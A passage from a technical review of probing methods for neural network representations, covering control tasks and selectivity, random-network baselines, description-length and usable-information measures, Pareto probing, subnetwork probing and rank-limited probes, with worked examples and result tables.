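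Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If selectivity is high, the probe does much better on the real task than it could by memorising an arbitrary tag for each word. Low selectivity shows that the probe was able to memorise the real tags, which makes its accuracy weaker evidence about the network, but it doesn't prove that the probe did memorise them.

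Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edge prediction, where the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A fixed random position for each word type would not work because sentences vary in length.

### How selective common probes are

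Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text with hand-made grammatical annotations. These are the results for part-of-speech tagging, in percent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
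| Linear, full rank | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags could easily come from a greater ability to memorise words. Reducing it to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

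The two smaller probes in the table have the same number of weights, but the one with hidden units got 80.6% of the random tags right, against 64.0% for the rank-10 linear probe. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. (One sentence of the paper gives the smaller hidden layer 45 units, but the introduction and the caption of the results table give 10.) Even the linear probe scored well, partly because it could memorise a few hundred common words, which make up more than half of ordinary English text.

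Dropout, which sets random inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time. It did not make the hidden-layer probes more selective on tagging. At a rate of 0.4, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Regularisation usually aims to close the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that memorises words does well on both, so closing that gap need not prevent memorisation. Early stopping had little effect on tagging.

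Small hidden layers, weight decay and less training data all made probes more selective for tagging, though not at every setting, and the right amount of weight decay was hard to guess in advance. Less data helps because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary facts. Dropout and early stopping generally did not help, but dropout raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8, and early stopping made the hidden-layer probes more selective on dependency edges.

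Dependency edges were harder to probe selectively. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words by multiplying their activations through a weight matrix. It reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The text of the 2019 preprint gives 16.7, but the paper's table lists that figure for the bilinear probe with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. Tuning raised its selectivity to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points. Hewitt and Liang suspect that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax, and accept that one might choose a hidden-layer probe for that reason.

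### Comparing layers and untrained networks

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Accuracy on the control task was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, so word identity was easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input. That may fully explain the first layer's lead of 0.6 points, though Hewitt writes in a blog post that the result doesn't confirm this and "merely reopens the question". Selectivity was not higher on the second layer for every probe. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

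An older check, the random-model baseline, is to train the same probe on the activations of an untrained network and see how much worse it does. Hewitt and Liang's version kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and passed them through an untrained recurrent network. A probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.1% of words correctly from this network and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gives no evidence that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. Linear probes also had almost equal real accuracy on the two, but they were more selective on the second layer, where control accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 75.7% on the untrained network. Probes on the second layer had less access to word identity, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that these probes must have relied on something the network had learned.

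*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random-model baseline into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found "responses" to photographs in a dead salmon.) One trains the same probe on B copies of the network with fresh random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to the language model BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies, although the margin grew in later layers. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers differed significantly. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is available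 in the token embeddings.

Probes do well on random networks because these networks scramble their input without destroying it, and a linear probe can often unscramble enough. This undercut a probing result in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which used 32,054 molecules to probe a network trained to design molecules. The score for predicting drug-likeness was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained one, and no property differed by more than 0.036. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so it had learned something that the probes weren't sensitive to.

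### Does control accuracy measure the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that a control task "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 Small. If the probe does all the work, control accuracy should be about the same whatever activations it gets. They compared two ordinary probes with a method of their own, which trains a prefix of 200 vectors, places it before the input and has the language model itself output the tag. They ran each method on the trained model and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset:

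| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden units | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy fell on the random model by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the probe with hidden units and 67 for prompting. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

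The two checks also gave different rankings of the methods. Prompting looks best by the random-model baseline, because its accuracy on the random model was barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. It looks worst by selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the probe with hidden units and 40.8 for logistic regression. Logistic regression ranks above the probe with hidden units on both checks.

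The objection is correct, but much of the method remains valid. Solving a control task takes two steps: identifying the word and recalling its random tag. The tags can only come from the probe, while the activations determine how easy the word is to identify. Probes that read the same activations have the same information about words, so differences in their control accuracy do reflect the probes, and the contrast between 26.0 and 4.5 on ELMo still holds. When one probe reads two different layers, control accuracy mainly shows how accessible word identity is in each, which is how Hewitt and Liang used it in their layer comparison. Control accuracy therefore does not measure the probe's capacity in isolation.

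Prompting fits neither case, because the trained prefix changes the model's activations, so the model does part of the memorising. A random model has little that the prefix can use. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but leave the question open.

Their results also show why label frequencies matter. Always guessing the most common tag scored 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control, so a method that ignores the activations had a selectivity of 6 points. All three selectivities on the random model were lower than that. Hewitt and Liang reduced this problem by drawing the random tags according to the frequencies of the real tags.

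Selectivity also depends on how hard the real task is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured selectivity throughout the training of language models. It was negative for two properties of a sentence's grammatical structure, because these depend mostly on context and are harder for a probe to read than an arbitrary label for each word. But selectivity for both rose steadily during training. A negative value therefore doesn't mean the network has learned nothing about the property, and selectivities for different tasks are hard to compare.

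A control task of this kind also needs the same types to appear in the training and test data. In the same paper, some probes predicted statistics of short word sequences, and no sequence appeared in both. The control probes could memorise nothing that helped on the test data, and they scored below zero because they did worse than predicting the average. Subtracting a negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. With a split like this, the held-out score already rules out memorised sequences, so selectivity adds nothing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits control tasks for its character-counting probes because, it argues, there is no link between words and labels to memorise. But the number of times a letter occurs in a word is fixed, so for counts within single words the argument holds only if the test words are absent from the probe's training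 data.

A more basic dispute, over whether a probe should be limited at all, comes from information theory and belongs with description length.

### Shuffled labels test something else

Many papers now use "control task" for a simpler procedure, shuffling the labels across examples. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring that all occurrences of a word share a label. That requirement lets a memorising probe succeed on the held-out part of a control task. Without it, no probe can beat chance on new examples, however large its capacity.

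Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used shuffled labels when probing whether two countries share a border. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models. The models' selectivity is therefore roughly accuracy minus one half, and it ranks them almost exactly as accuracy does. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences but kept each label's position within the sequence. Its control probes scored within 0.4 percentage points of what is achievable from position alone. This comparison is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but it provides little evidence about memorisation.

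*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its test with random labels supports. Its attention probes predicted a reasoning model's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for linear probes. Attention probes trained on random labels did no better than chance. *Reasoning Theater* concludes that its probes read out information rather than doing extra computation themselves. But even a probe capable of solving the questions unaided would fail this test, because random labels would not train it to solve them. The attention probes may well be reading information that is spread over many tokens, but testing that would require a control task at which a powerful probe could succeed.

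### Controlling for position and surface differences

A probe might exploit information other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies the same idea to position. Its probes separate hidden states that recover a correct answer from those that don't. States at some positions in the reasoning succeed more often than others, so a probe could do well by decoding the position and predicting its usual success rate.

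The paper uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang give all tokens of a word the same tag. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps every position's success rate but randomises which questions are labelled as successes. A probe that uses only the position would score about the same on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The probes scored higher on the real labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.263 AUROC with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B.

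When the two classes come from different sources, they may differ in many ways that need to be controlled for. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studies probes for detecting whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The probe learns to separate the suspect questions from a reference set that the model has presumably not seen. If the sets differ in topic, date or style, the probe can separate them without detecting any memory of the questions. Braun therefore trains a second classifier on features that don't depend on what the model remembers, such as character sequences, text length and token embeddings. On WikiMIA, a common test set split by date, this classifier was right about 86% of the time, so Braun's procedure gives no verdict for that dataset.

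Braun found that subtracting the second classifier's accuracy from the probe's fails as a test because the second classifier overfits too. In simulations with no memorisation, the second classifier's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0% as the number of control features rose from 96 to 1,200. This widened the difference between the two classifiers and raised the rate of false alarms from 3% to 99%, although the test was meant to keep it at 5%. Adding more control features as a precaution can therefore make a false alarm almost certain.

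Braun addresses this by testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The second classifier's accuracy is the same at every layer, so it cancels out when layers are compared. But the accuracy of a probe that detects only surface differences can also change with depth, and in one simulation this caused false alarms 72% of the time. Braun estimates that change by splitting the reference set in two and probing for the difference between the halves, since the model has seen neither. Subtracting this baseline reduced the false-alarm rate to 5%.

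On real models, even the corrected procedure was less certain than it first appeared. Braun tested a model whose developers had deliberately included a random subset of a benchmark in its training data, with 7 copies of each question in one condition and 50 in another. One of four tests gave p = 0.0075, in the condition with 7 copies. However, the baseline was also an estimate, and across different random splits it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test's null distribution. Including that variation raised p to 0.0745, so none of the four tests showed that the model had seen the questions.

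### Controlling for output confidence

A probe can also find something real that was available without it. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* studies linear probes that predict where a language model does badly at guessing the next token. The model's output already offers a clue, namely the probability it gives to its top guess. The paper measures what the probe adds by means of a partial correlation:

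1. Convert the probe's scores, the model's losses and the control variables to ranks.
2. Use linear regression to remove whatever the controls can predict from both the scores and the losses. The standard controls are the top probability and the length of the activation vector.
3. Correlate what is left.

For the smallest GPT-2, the correlation dropped from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, and between 43.8% and 75.8% in individual models.

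A probe trained on shuffled labels had an average correlation of only 0.014, but this check cannot rule out a probe that reads only confidence. Shuffling also breaks the link between confidence and loss, so such a probe would have passed too.

The choice of controls affects how much of the probe's signal remains. Adding the entropy of the model's output distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, lowered GPT-2's figure from 0.289 to 0.211. Adding instead a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer's activations left 0.140. A probe that detects confidence has not overfitted, since confidence predicts errors. But anyone using it as a monitor could get most of the same signal from the output, so the useful figure is what remains after controlling for everything the user can already see.

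That remainder varies a lot between models of similar size. It was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B. The paper treats anything up to 0.15 as undetectable, because random, shuffled and undertrained probes score near or below that level.

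## Description length and the debate over simple probes

Selectivity favours weak probes, since a strong one can memorise random tags almost as well as real ones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Each step of their argument is sound or close to it, but the resulting measure gives a language model's activations the same score as an encrypted text.

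### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits that the activations R reveal about the labels T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average uncertainty about a label before seeing the activation. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who makes the best possible use of the activation. The argument has three premises:

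1. A network computes its activations from the sentence, and no computation can add information about the label. So the activations hold at most as much information about it as the sentence does.
2. Two different sentences almost never produce the same activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore hold all of the sentence's information about the label.
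3. A probe's average loss on new data, in bits, cannot fall below H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives an estimate of the mutual information that is never too high, and a weak probe only makes it looser.

It follows that the best probe is the one with the lowest loss. For English part-of-speech tags, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least 3.38 bits about a tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would show only that they hold at least 3.11. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether a probe found the tags in the activations or learned the task itself, which Pimentel and colleagues call a "false dichotomy". They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising a lot of words. (But selectivity concerns what the probe memorises from its labels, which is no evidence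 of what the network knows.)

The second premise ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which matters little. The third is a bigger problem in practice. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the best. BERT's estimate for part-of-speech tags was higher than fastText's in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The true difference cannot be negative, because BERT's activation in principle determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. The best Turkish probe on BERT must therefore have missed at least 0.13 bits, so even strong probes gave estimates too loose to rank the two.

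### The encrypted copy

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, note that intercepted messages in cipher have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can read them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, apply this example to probes. Suppose a network's output is an encrypted copy of its input. All three premises still hold. The copy contains everything the sentence does, so it has the same mutual information with the labels as BERT's activations. But a linear probe would do no better than guessing, and the strongest probe would have to break the cipher.

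Pimentel and colleagues accept this kind of consequence. They prove that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and conclude that looking for syntax there is "nonsensical" under their definition. A perfect probe would measure a fact about language, such as how much context helps determine a word's tag. They acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

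Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped develop the original framework, later revised it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They write that with unlimited data and computation there would be no point in using pretrained networks. Their new measure depends on how many labelled examples the probe has seen, and it can be negative. With very little data, probes overfitted to BERT's high-dimensional activations, and their predictions were worse than predictions that ignored the activations.

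### Usable information

Xu and colleagues define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve with the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest without them. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it is about zero for the encrypted copy if V contains only linear probes.

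Processing an activation further can increase its V-information about a label, even though it cannot increase the mutual information. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is 1 when they differ. The mutual information is 1 bit, but the best linear probe does no better than chance, so the linear V-information is 0. If the next layer adds a third coordinate equal to ab, a linear probe can compute the label as a + b − 2ab, and the linear V-information rises to 1 bit.

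Similarly, researchers studying a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello could recover the colour of each piece with non-linear probes but not with linear ones. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work well if the labels are "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece". A piece's colour depends on whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player has, the same kind of combination as in the example. The non-linear probes had found real information, but they were computing the colour themselves from these two simpler facts.

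This case supports both sides of the debate. Training does not directly reward a network for making a property linearly readable, so a linear probe can miss something that the network represents in another form. Non-linear probes can find it, but their success is weaker evidence that the network itself computes the property. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family V as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property, so a linear probe's failure is evidence only against linear storage. Whether the network or the probe computes the property matters less for a monitor, which only has to be accurate on new data.

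To use V-information, the researcher chooses V and assumes they can find the best predictor in it. Xu and colleagues bound the error from having only N examples. The bound grows with the capacity of V and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a large V brings back overfitting.

Hewitt and colleagues also used V-information to revisit why ELMo's first layer gives better part-of-speech tags than its second. Subtracting the score of a probe on word embeddings from the score of a probe on a layer penalises the layer for any word information it has lost. They instead trained one probe on the embedding and the layer together, and another on the embedding with zeros in place of the layer. The difference between the two probes' scores measures only what the layer adds. For fine-grained tags, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The new method gave 0.21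 and 0.20, so most of the first layer's lead came from word information already in the embeddings.

### The online code

Description length also accounts for how much data a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, transmitting a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. But the receiver also has to obtain the probe, which takes additional bits.

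In the online code, the receiver trains the probe from the labels already sent:

1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Both parties train identical probes on those labels, using the same random seed.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block of labels. Both then retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

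The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov send 0.1% of the labels in the first block, and each later block roughly doubles the total sent so far. The baseline is the uniform code, which uses no probe and costs n log₂ K bits for n labels. Dividing the uniform length by the online length gives the compression.

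As an example, take 16 yes/no labels, which cost 16 bits in the uniform code, and two sets of activations, A and B. The probabilities in this table are those the probe gives to each correct label:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no labels | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 labels | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
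| 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | 5.4 | | 9.5 |

The compression is 3.0 for A and 1.7 for B. The property is easier to learn from A, even though probes trained on all 16 labels might be equally accurate on both. Overfitting makes the code longer because confident mistakes add many bits. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.1, encoding that label takes 3.3 bits. A probe that overfits the small early blocks can therefore need more bits than the uniform code.

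### The variational code and random tags

In the variational code, the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly, but only as precisely as necessary. Both parties first agree on a prior distribution α for the weights. Training then produces a distribution β over the weights instead of single values, and the length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + average cost of the labels under β

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β departs from α. A weight adds no bits if it keeps its prior distribution and many if it needs a precise value. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours zeros, so training also removes unneeded units from the probe.

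They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. In this table, layer 0 is ELMo's word embeddings, and each cell gives the real task first and the control task second:

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
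| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random tags differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. After pruning, the probe's two hidden layers had 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took more bits to encode. Accuracy and description length measure different things, though Voita and Titov say that accuracy is "wrong" here. A random tag depends only on the word, which the embedding identifies, whereas a real tag can depend on context. With enough data, a probe can therefore predict the random tags better, but it has to learn a much longer list of words and their tags to do so.

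Code lengths were also more stable than accuracies. On layer 0, the real tags had a shorter code than the random tags at all ten probe sizes, but the random tags had higher accuracy at some of them. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length.

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. On layer 1, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, and the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The online and variational codes mostly agreed across seven tasks. One exception was coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) on layer 2, where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8) but the online code was clearly shorter for the trained one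 (55 against 65).

### How dataset size changes the ranking

A description length sums the losses at every training-set size up to n, so it depends on n. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that changing n can change which layer looks best. With 461 labelled words, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code for part-of-speech tags, 12% shorter than layer 1's, but with 474,838 words its code was 76% longer than layer 1's. Probes learn quickly from layer 0's simple embeddings, but those embeddings lack context that matters when there is more data.

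Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss ε instead of the amount of data. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches that loss. Their surplus description length adds up only the part of the loss above ε:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. With ε = 0.1, the probe needed 237,967 examples on layer 1 and all 474,838 on layer 2, and it never reached the target on layer 0. With only 461 examples, both measures gave just a lower bound for every layer, which is a more honest answer than a ranking. The researcher still has to choose ε and the training procedure.

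Researchers also still have to choose a family of probes, as Hewitt and colleagues note, although Voita and Titov found their conclusions stable across the probe sizes they tried. The variational code also depends on the prior, which researchers can set to favour almost any kind of probe.

### Accuracy–complexity curves

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) make that last point in *Pareto Probing* and propose reporting a range of probes instead of one. They plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep the Pareto frontier, the probes that no other probe beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. In Hewitt and Liang's tagging results, with control accuracy as the measure of complexity, the probe with 10 hidden units is not on the frontier, because the full linear probe did equally well on the real tags and memorised fewer random ones. The probe with 1,000 units stays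 on the frontier because it leads by 0.1 points on the real tags. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises how well a set of activations does across all levels of complexity.

*Pareto Probing* measures the complexity of a linear probe by the rank of its weight matrix W or by W's nuclear norm. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values of W, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Each singular value measures how strongly W responds along one of its independent directions. Adding λ times the nuclear norm to the training loss pushes the smaller singular values towards zero, so λ adjusts complexity smoothly, while a rank limit (set by factoring W) changes it in whole steps. For each language, task and type of activation, the study trained 50 probes with each method.

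For non-linear probes, the complexity axis is accuracy on training data with shuffled labels. This shows how much a probe can memorise, which held-out accuracy on shuffled labels does not.

On part-of-speech tags, the simplest linear probes did better with arbitrary codes for each word than with BERT in all five languages tested. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, BERT did worse than both these codes and fastText at every level of complexity. The study calls it a "nonsensical result" that word codes seem to encode more linguistic structure than BERT, and attributes it to the task, since looking up a word's tag in the training data gives 86% accuracy in English. The comparison also favoured the word codes because training adjusted their vectors along with the probe, while the complexity measure covered only W.

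The results were more plausible on a harder task, in which probes predicted the full grammatical structure of a sentence. The English hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the word codes. BERT also scored highest in three of the other four languages, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27. These figures depend on the complexity measure and on the range of complexity included, which must have an upper limit for the area to be finite.

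### Probing by removing weights

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, probe BERT by learning a mask that sets some of its weights to zero and leaves the rest at their trained values. They also train a small output layer on top. The training loss penalizes the expected number of weights kept. If the remaining subnetwork performs the task well, they take that as evidence that BERT already contained the computation the task needs.

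They compared this with a probe that had one hidden layer, using both trained BERT and a copy with all weights reset at random:

| Task | Subnetwork: trained | Hidden layer: trained | Subnetwork: random | Hidden layer: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

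For parsing and named entities, the subnetwork probe scored higher on the trained network and lower on the random one. For part-of-speech tags, it scored higher on both, so the random-network result is not evidence that the probe itself learns less of that task.

Cao and colleagues measure complexity by the number of bits needed to transmit the probe. BERT has 72 weight matrices of 768 × 768, and a mask that keeps or deletes each whole matrix takes 72 bits. With this mask, accuracy on tagging and parsing was still high, whereas the hidden-layer probe's accuracy fell sharply at about 20,000 bits. But the bit counts leave out the output layer, which both methods also train and which has 768 weights per tag in the tagging task. A mask also changes the network's activations, so the method no longer probes the original ones. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks alone adapted an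 image network to new tasks, so a detailed mask can itself learn something.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the online code, but they don't all report it the same way. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which studies how networks encode features of speech sounds, divides the uniform length by the online length, so a higher ratio is better. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the online length by the uniform length, so a lower ratio is better.

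*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with control tasks to probe a time-series model. Its criterion for a good probe is that encoding the control labels should take about as many bits as the uniform code, or more. This criterion suits labels that contain nothing to memorise, but it would be too strict for Hewitt and Liang's control task. Voita and Titov's probes compressed that task's random tags by a factor of 7 to 17, because the same words recur with the same tags.

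Recent papers also use the other methods. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses V-information to compare representations, and *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses subnetwork probing.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapt the online code to fine-tuning, which changes the language model's own weights. They take the online code length and subtract the bits needed to encode the same number of new labels with the final model. The excess is the information absorbed in training that helps predict new labels. In the 16-label example, suppose the final probe gives each new label a probability of 0.95, whether it reads A or B. Encoding 16 new labels then takes 1.2 bits, so the excess is 4.2 bits for A and 8.3 for B. For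 coin-toss labels, the excess is close to zero because nothing the model learns from them helps predict new ones.

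## Limiting the rank of a single probe

A rank limit caps the number of directions in activation space that a probe can read. Researchers have used such limits more to estimate how much of a network's activation space a property takes up than to prevent overfitting. Probes often need only a few directions, but the number they need is weak evidence of how many directions carry the property.

### Training at low rank and truncating afterwards

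The most direct method is to train the two thin factors of W = LR by gradient descent. Gradient descent cannot choose the rank r, because r is an integer. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) therefore trains a separate probe for each rank tested.

The alternative is to penalise the nuclear norm, the sum of W's singular values, as Pimentel and colleagues did in *Pareto Probing*. The nuclear norm is the closest convex approximation to the rank, so a linear softmax probe with this penalty has no local minima that are worse than the best solution. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose the goal is to approximate a fixed matrix M by minimising

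½‖W − M‖² + λ‖W‖\*

where ‖W‖\* is the nuclear norm. The solution subtracts λ from each of M's singular values and sets any that would become negative to zero. With singular values of 5, 2 and 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the result is 4.5, 1.5 and 0, so the rank falls to 2. A ridge penalty of the same strength would divide all three by 1.5 and leave the rank at 3. (Pimentel and colleagues equate the squared nuclear norm with a Gaussian prior on the weights, but a Gaussian prior gives the ridge penalty.)

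Factoring prevents the probe from computing some functions, whereas the nuclear norm penalty only discourages them. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) favors the penalty when there are few labels, because the number of labels caps the rank and leaves few ranks to try. The nuclear norm of W is the minimum of ½(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²) over all factorizations of W into L and R, so a ridge penalty on both factors acts as a nuclear norm penalty on their product.

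Truncation can also limit a probe's rank after training. Singular value decomposition splits the trained matrix W into rank-1 pieces, and truncation keeps the r pieces with the largest singular values. This gives the rank-r matrix whose weights are closest to W's, but not necessarily the one whose predictions are closest. Suppose a probe has two outputs, one equal to 3 times the first coordinate and the other equal to the second coordinate. If the coordinates have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, the outputs have standard deviations of 0.3 and 10. Truncating to rank 1 keeps the first output because its weight is larger, and so loses almost all the variation in the outputs. A rank-1 map trained to reproduce the outputs would keep the second. Lenses, too, can be either truncated after training or trained at low rank.

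### Which probes a rank limit affects

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the last row of a K-class probe's W from every row changes no predictions. The last row is then zero, so a K-class probe never needs a rank above K − 1. For 45 part-of-speech tags, a rank limit of 44 therefore has no effect. Hewitt and Liang's limit of 10 restricted their probe but lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

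Even a rank-1 probe can separate any number of classes that lie in order along a single direction. It reduces the activation to one number t and scores each class with a linear function of t. If class k has slope 2k and intercept −k², the class whose k is nearest to t gets the highest score.

A rank limit gives little protection against overfitting when labels are scarce. If there are fewer examples than dimensions and the activations are in general position, training can find a direction along which the examples' projections take any chosen values. A rank-1 probe trained on 300 prompts with 4,096-dimensional activations can fit any assignment of ten classes to those prompts, including a random one. Such a probe still needs a ridge penalty or a fixed projection.

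Some probes with a single output can also have a high rank, because they compare two activations. A bilinear probe for grammatical links between words scores a pair as

s = hᵢᵀ A hⱼ

where A is a d × d matrix. Writing A = LᵀR, where L and R have r rows each, limits its rank. The probe then projects one word with L and the other with R and takes the dot product.

### The structural probe

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) used a probe of this kind to look for entire parse trees. A dependency parse tree links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "the dog chased a cat", the links are the–dog, dog–chased, cat–chased and a–cat. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, which is 2 for "dog" and "cat" and 4 for "the" and "a".

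The structural probe learns a k × d matrix B such that the squared distance between two projected words,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

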